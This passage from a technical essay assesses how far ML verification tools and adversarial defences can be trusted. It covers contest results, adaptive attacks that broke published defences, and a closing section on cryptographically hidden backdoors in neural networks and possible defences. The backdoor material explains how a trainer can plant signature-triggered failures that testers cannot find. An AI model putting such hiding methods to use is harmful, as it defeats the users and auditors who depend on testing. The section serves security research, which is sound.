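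5. When the simulations run out or no box is left to cut, add up the volume of the violating boxes and divide by the volume of the whole input space.

The method assumes that the margin is smooth within each of a set of regions, though it may jump between them. The theory also assumes that the settings controlling the Gaussian process's smoothness are known, and requires the model to pass a check on its first samples. Even then, the main error bounds apply only if the wrongly labelled volume is already below a chosen tolerance. These bounds are therefore much harder to rely on than the 3/n bound, which needs only independent tests.

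In the 2026 falsification contest, only Part-X reported 95% confidence intervals for the share of inputs that fail. Khandait and colleagues published the intervals without analysing them in depth, but the random search results allow a rough check. The number of failures random search found, divided by the number of simulations it used, estimates the same share. The table covers instance 2, where the rules constrained the input format.

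| Requirement | Random search: successful runs out of 10 (average simulations) | Failing share implied by random search | Part-X's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (line of cars) | 10 (16.4) | 6.1% | 28% to 89% |
| CC5 (line of cars) | 10 (37.4) | 2.7% | 21% to 59% |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 (47.9) | 2.1% | 0% to 7.7% |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 (74.1) | 1.3% | 0% to 0% |
| CCx (line of cars) | 6 (396.7) | 0.07% | 0% to 0% |
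| AT1 (road speed) | 0 | below 0.02% | 0% to 0.06% |
| CC4 (line of cars) | 0 | below 0.02% | 0% to 0% |

The intervals for AT54 and AT1 agree with random search. The others are too high when failures are fairly common and zero when failures are rarer.

The two methods may not have searched the same inputs, so we can't yet attribute the result to Part-X. For the transmission, the rules only limit the throttle and brake to changing at most once every five seconds, and the contest report doesn't give the number of control points that either method used. The true share for AT52 in Part-X's format could therefore differ from 1.3%.

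The volume of the failing region can't be zero, though. Part-X itself found a failure of AT52 in all ten runs, after 66.5 simulations on average, and the validator confirmed every one. If the margin is smooth around a failing input, as the method assumes, slightly different inputs fail too, so the region has some volume. The interval from 0% to 0% is therefore wrong for any number of control points.

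For the line of cars, the rules are stricter and prescribe 20 segments per input, so a difference in format is less likely. As with AT52, Part-X found confirmed failures of CCx in all ten runs but reported a share of zero. It found none for CC4, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found confirmed failures in eight of ten runs, so CC4 is false for some inputs that the rules allow. If Part-X used the prescribed format, its upper limit of zero is wrong, although the true share may be tiny. If it used fewer control points, its result covers only a small part of the allowed inputs and may miss all the failures.

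The intervals that are too high have a similar problem. Part-X starts with 20 points spread across the whole box, and on CC1 at least half of its runs found no failure among them. If 28% of the inputs failed, 20 random points would all pass only about once in 800 tries. The interval therefore conflicts with Part-X's own results as well as with random search.

The zeros probably come from the way Part-X adds up volume. The 2021 version counts a box only if the model predicts failure everywhere in it. The running example fails between 3.4 and 3.6. If we keep halving the range from 0 to 4, it takes six cuts to get a box entirely inside this interval, either 3.4375 to 3.5 or 3.5 to 3.5625. With fewer cuts, the reported share is zero even if the search has already found the failure at 3.5.

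The line of cars has two inputs with 20 segments each, so each test is described by 40 numbers. In the contest, Part-X was allowed 2,000 simulations and ran at least 20 in each new unlabelled box, so it could examine at most about 100 boxes. That is too few to split the range of every number even once in one part of the space, let alone isolate small failing regions. An engineer who gets an interval from 0% to 0% should check whether the run found any failures, and treat the interval as a product of the model rather than a bound on risk.

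### Answering "holds" without a proof

SobolBox, the black-box tool from the verification contests, returns "holds" when its search finds no counterexample. It checks the requirement against only the range of outputs that the search has reached. Unlike a range from bound propagation, this range can be narrower than the true one, so SobolBox can return "holds" even when the network violates the requirement.

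Kaulen and colleagues' detailed results show which benchmarks produced its 55 wrong or unsupported results in 2025, and which produced the 437 counted with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Benchmark | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 21 | 403 |
| Logical formulas | 33 | 33 |
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 1 |

The whole increase of 382 comes from "holds" answers on sentence classification.

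The lower count almost certainly understates the errors. Without the tolerance, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 647 violations and SobolBox with 795 "holds" answers on the same 1,080 questions. These total 1,442, so the organisers credited both answers on at least 362 questions, and one of the two must be wrong each time. Four other tools reported between 636 and 647 violations, so α,β-CROWN is unlikely to have been wrong about most of them.

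These results fit the formula for a failed attack. About 60% of the sentence questions had violations, and SobolBox found 215 of the 647, a detection rate of 33%. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.33, the formula gives a 50% chance that a requirement is false after the search finds nothing. Of the 795 "holds" answers that SobolBox first got credit for, 382, or 48%, were wrong.

On ACAS Xu, by contrast, SobolBox found 43 of the 47 violations. Someone who assumed the same 91% detection rate for the sentence questions would have expected about 12% of the "holds" answers to be wrong. The rates probably differ, again, because ACAS Xu has five inputs and the sentence networks have 30.

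The 33 errors on logical formulas probably have another cause. Half the formulas have no solution, so if SobolBox had answered "holds" whenever its search found nothing, some of those answers should have been right. But it earned no credit for "holds" there. The penalties may instead be for "violated" answers without a valid counterexample.

NNV may have had a related problem on CIFAR-100. For large networks it can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on samples and computes a range that should contain the output for a new random input with a stated probability. Without the tolerance, NNV came first on this benchmark, with 190 "holds" answers out of 200 questions and no violations. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and NNV came last. Kaulen and colleagues don't say which method produced the 19 answers, but a range that contains the outputs for nearly all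 random inputs can miss the outputs for the few inputs an attacker would choose.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Research on defences against attacks has a longer record of searches that found nothing. In their 2018 study of gradient masking, Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of nine recently accepted defences and partly broke a seventh. After that, researchers were expected to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to its design.

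*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and found ways around all of them, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Often the earlier attack had targeted only one part of the defence or used a loss that was hard to minimise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that most of the language model defences it examined failed against stronger attackers that adapted to them.

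Tramèr and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate different mistakes, so breaking all 13 doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But there is reason to expect many failures, since a defence can look good enough to publish either because it works or because its inventors' attack was weak, and the published results alone may not show which explanation is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that only 10% of new defences work and the inventors' own tests expose 80% of the rest. Out of 100 defences, the 10 good ones and 18 bad ones survive, so 64% of the survivors are bad. Independent attacks are valuable because they can expose some of these. People who didn't design a defence are more likely to try something its inventors overlooked, and they have less reason to stop when an attack fails.

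### Failures that no efficient search can find

Better attacks can't always find a counterexample when one exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how someone who trains a network could hide failures that are practically impossible for anyone else to find.

One of their methods uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge a signature in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer adds a part to the network that treats some details of the input as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

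The trainer can slightly change any input so that it carries a valid signature, which means failures exist close to every input. But a tester who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find an input where the network differs from the honest version. Reading the weights might reveal that the network checks for a signature, but the tester still couldn't produce a valid one.

The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, but nobody has proved it. A complete verifier could still find the failure in principle, but it could take far too long to be practical.

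Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. These apply to a simpler kind of training, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer learns. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws the random weights from a slightly altered distribution. For one kind of network, detecting the change is as hard as continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems used in modern cryptography. For a network with one layer of ReLU units, the proof assumes the hardness of a version of sparse principal component analysis, which searches for a hidden pattern involving only a few variables. These proofs don't cover the usual way of training deep networks, where every layer learns.

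Later work has looked for defences that don't need to detect the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove its effect by never giving the network the suspicious input directly. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear function f with f(0) = 0, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user can pick r at random, run the network on x + r and on r, and subtract the second result from the first. Neither input is likely to carry the trigger, even if x does. Repeating this with different values of r protects against occasional errors. The method is proven to work when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials, but most image and language tasks have no known structure of this kind.

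*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The paper assumes that the trigger is random and that the attacker's method must work for most triggers. Under these assumptions, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For the much larger class of all reasonably small circuits, the paper shows that no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. It is unclear where trained neural networks fall between these two cases.
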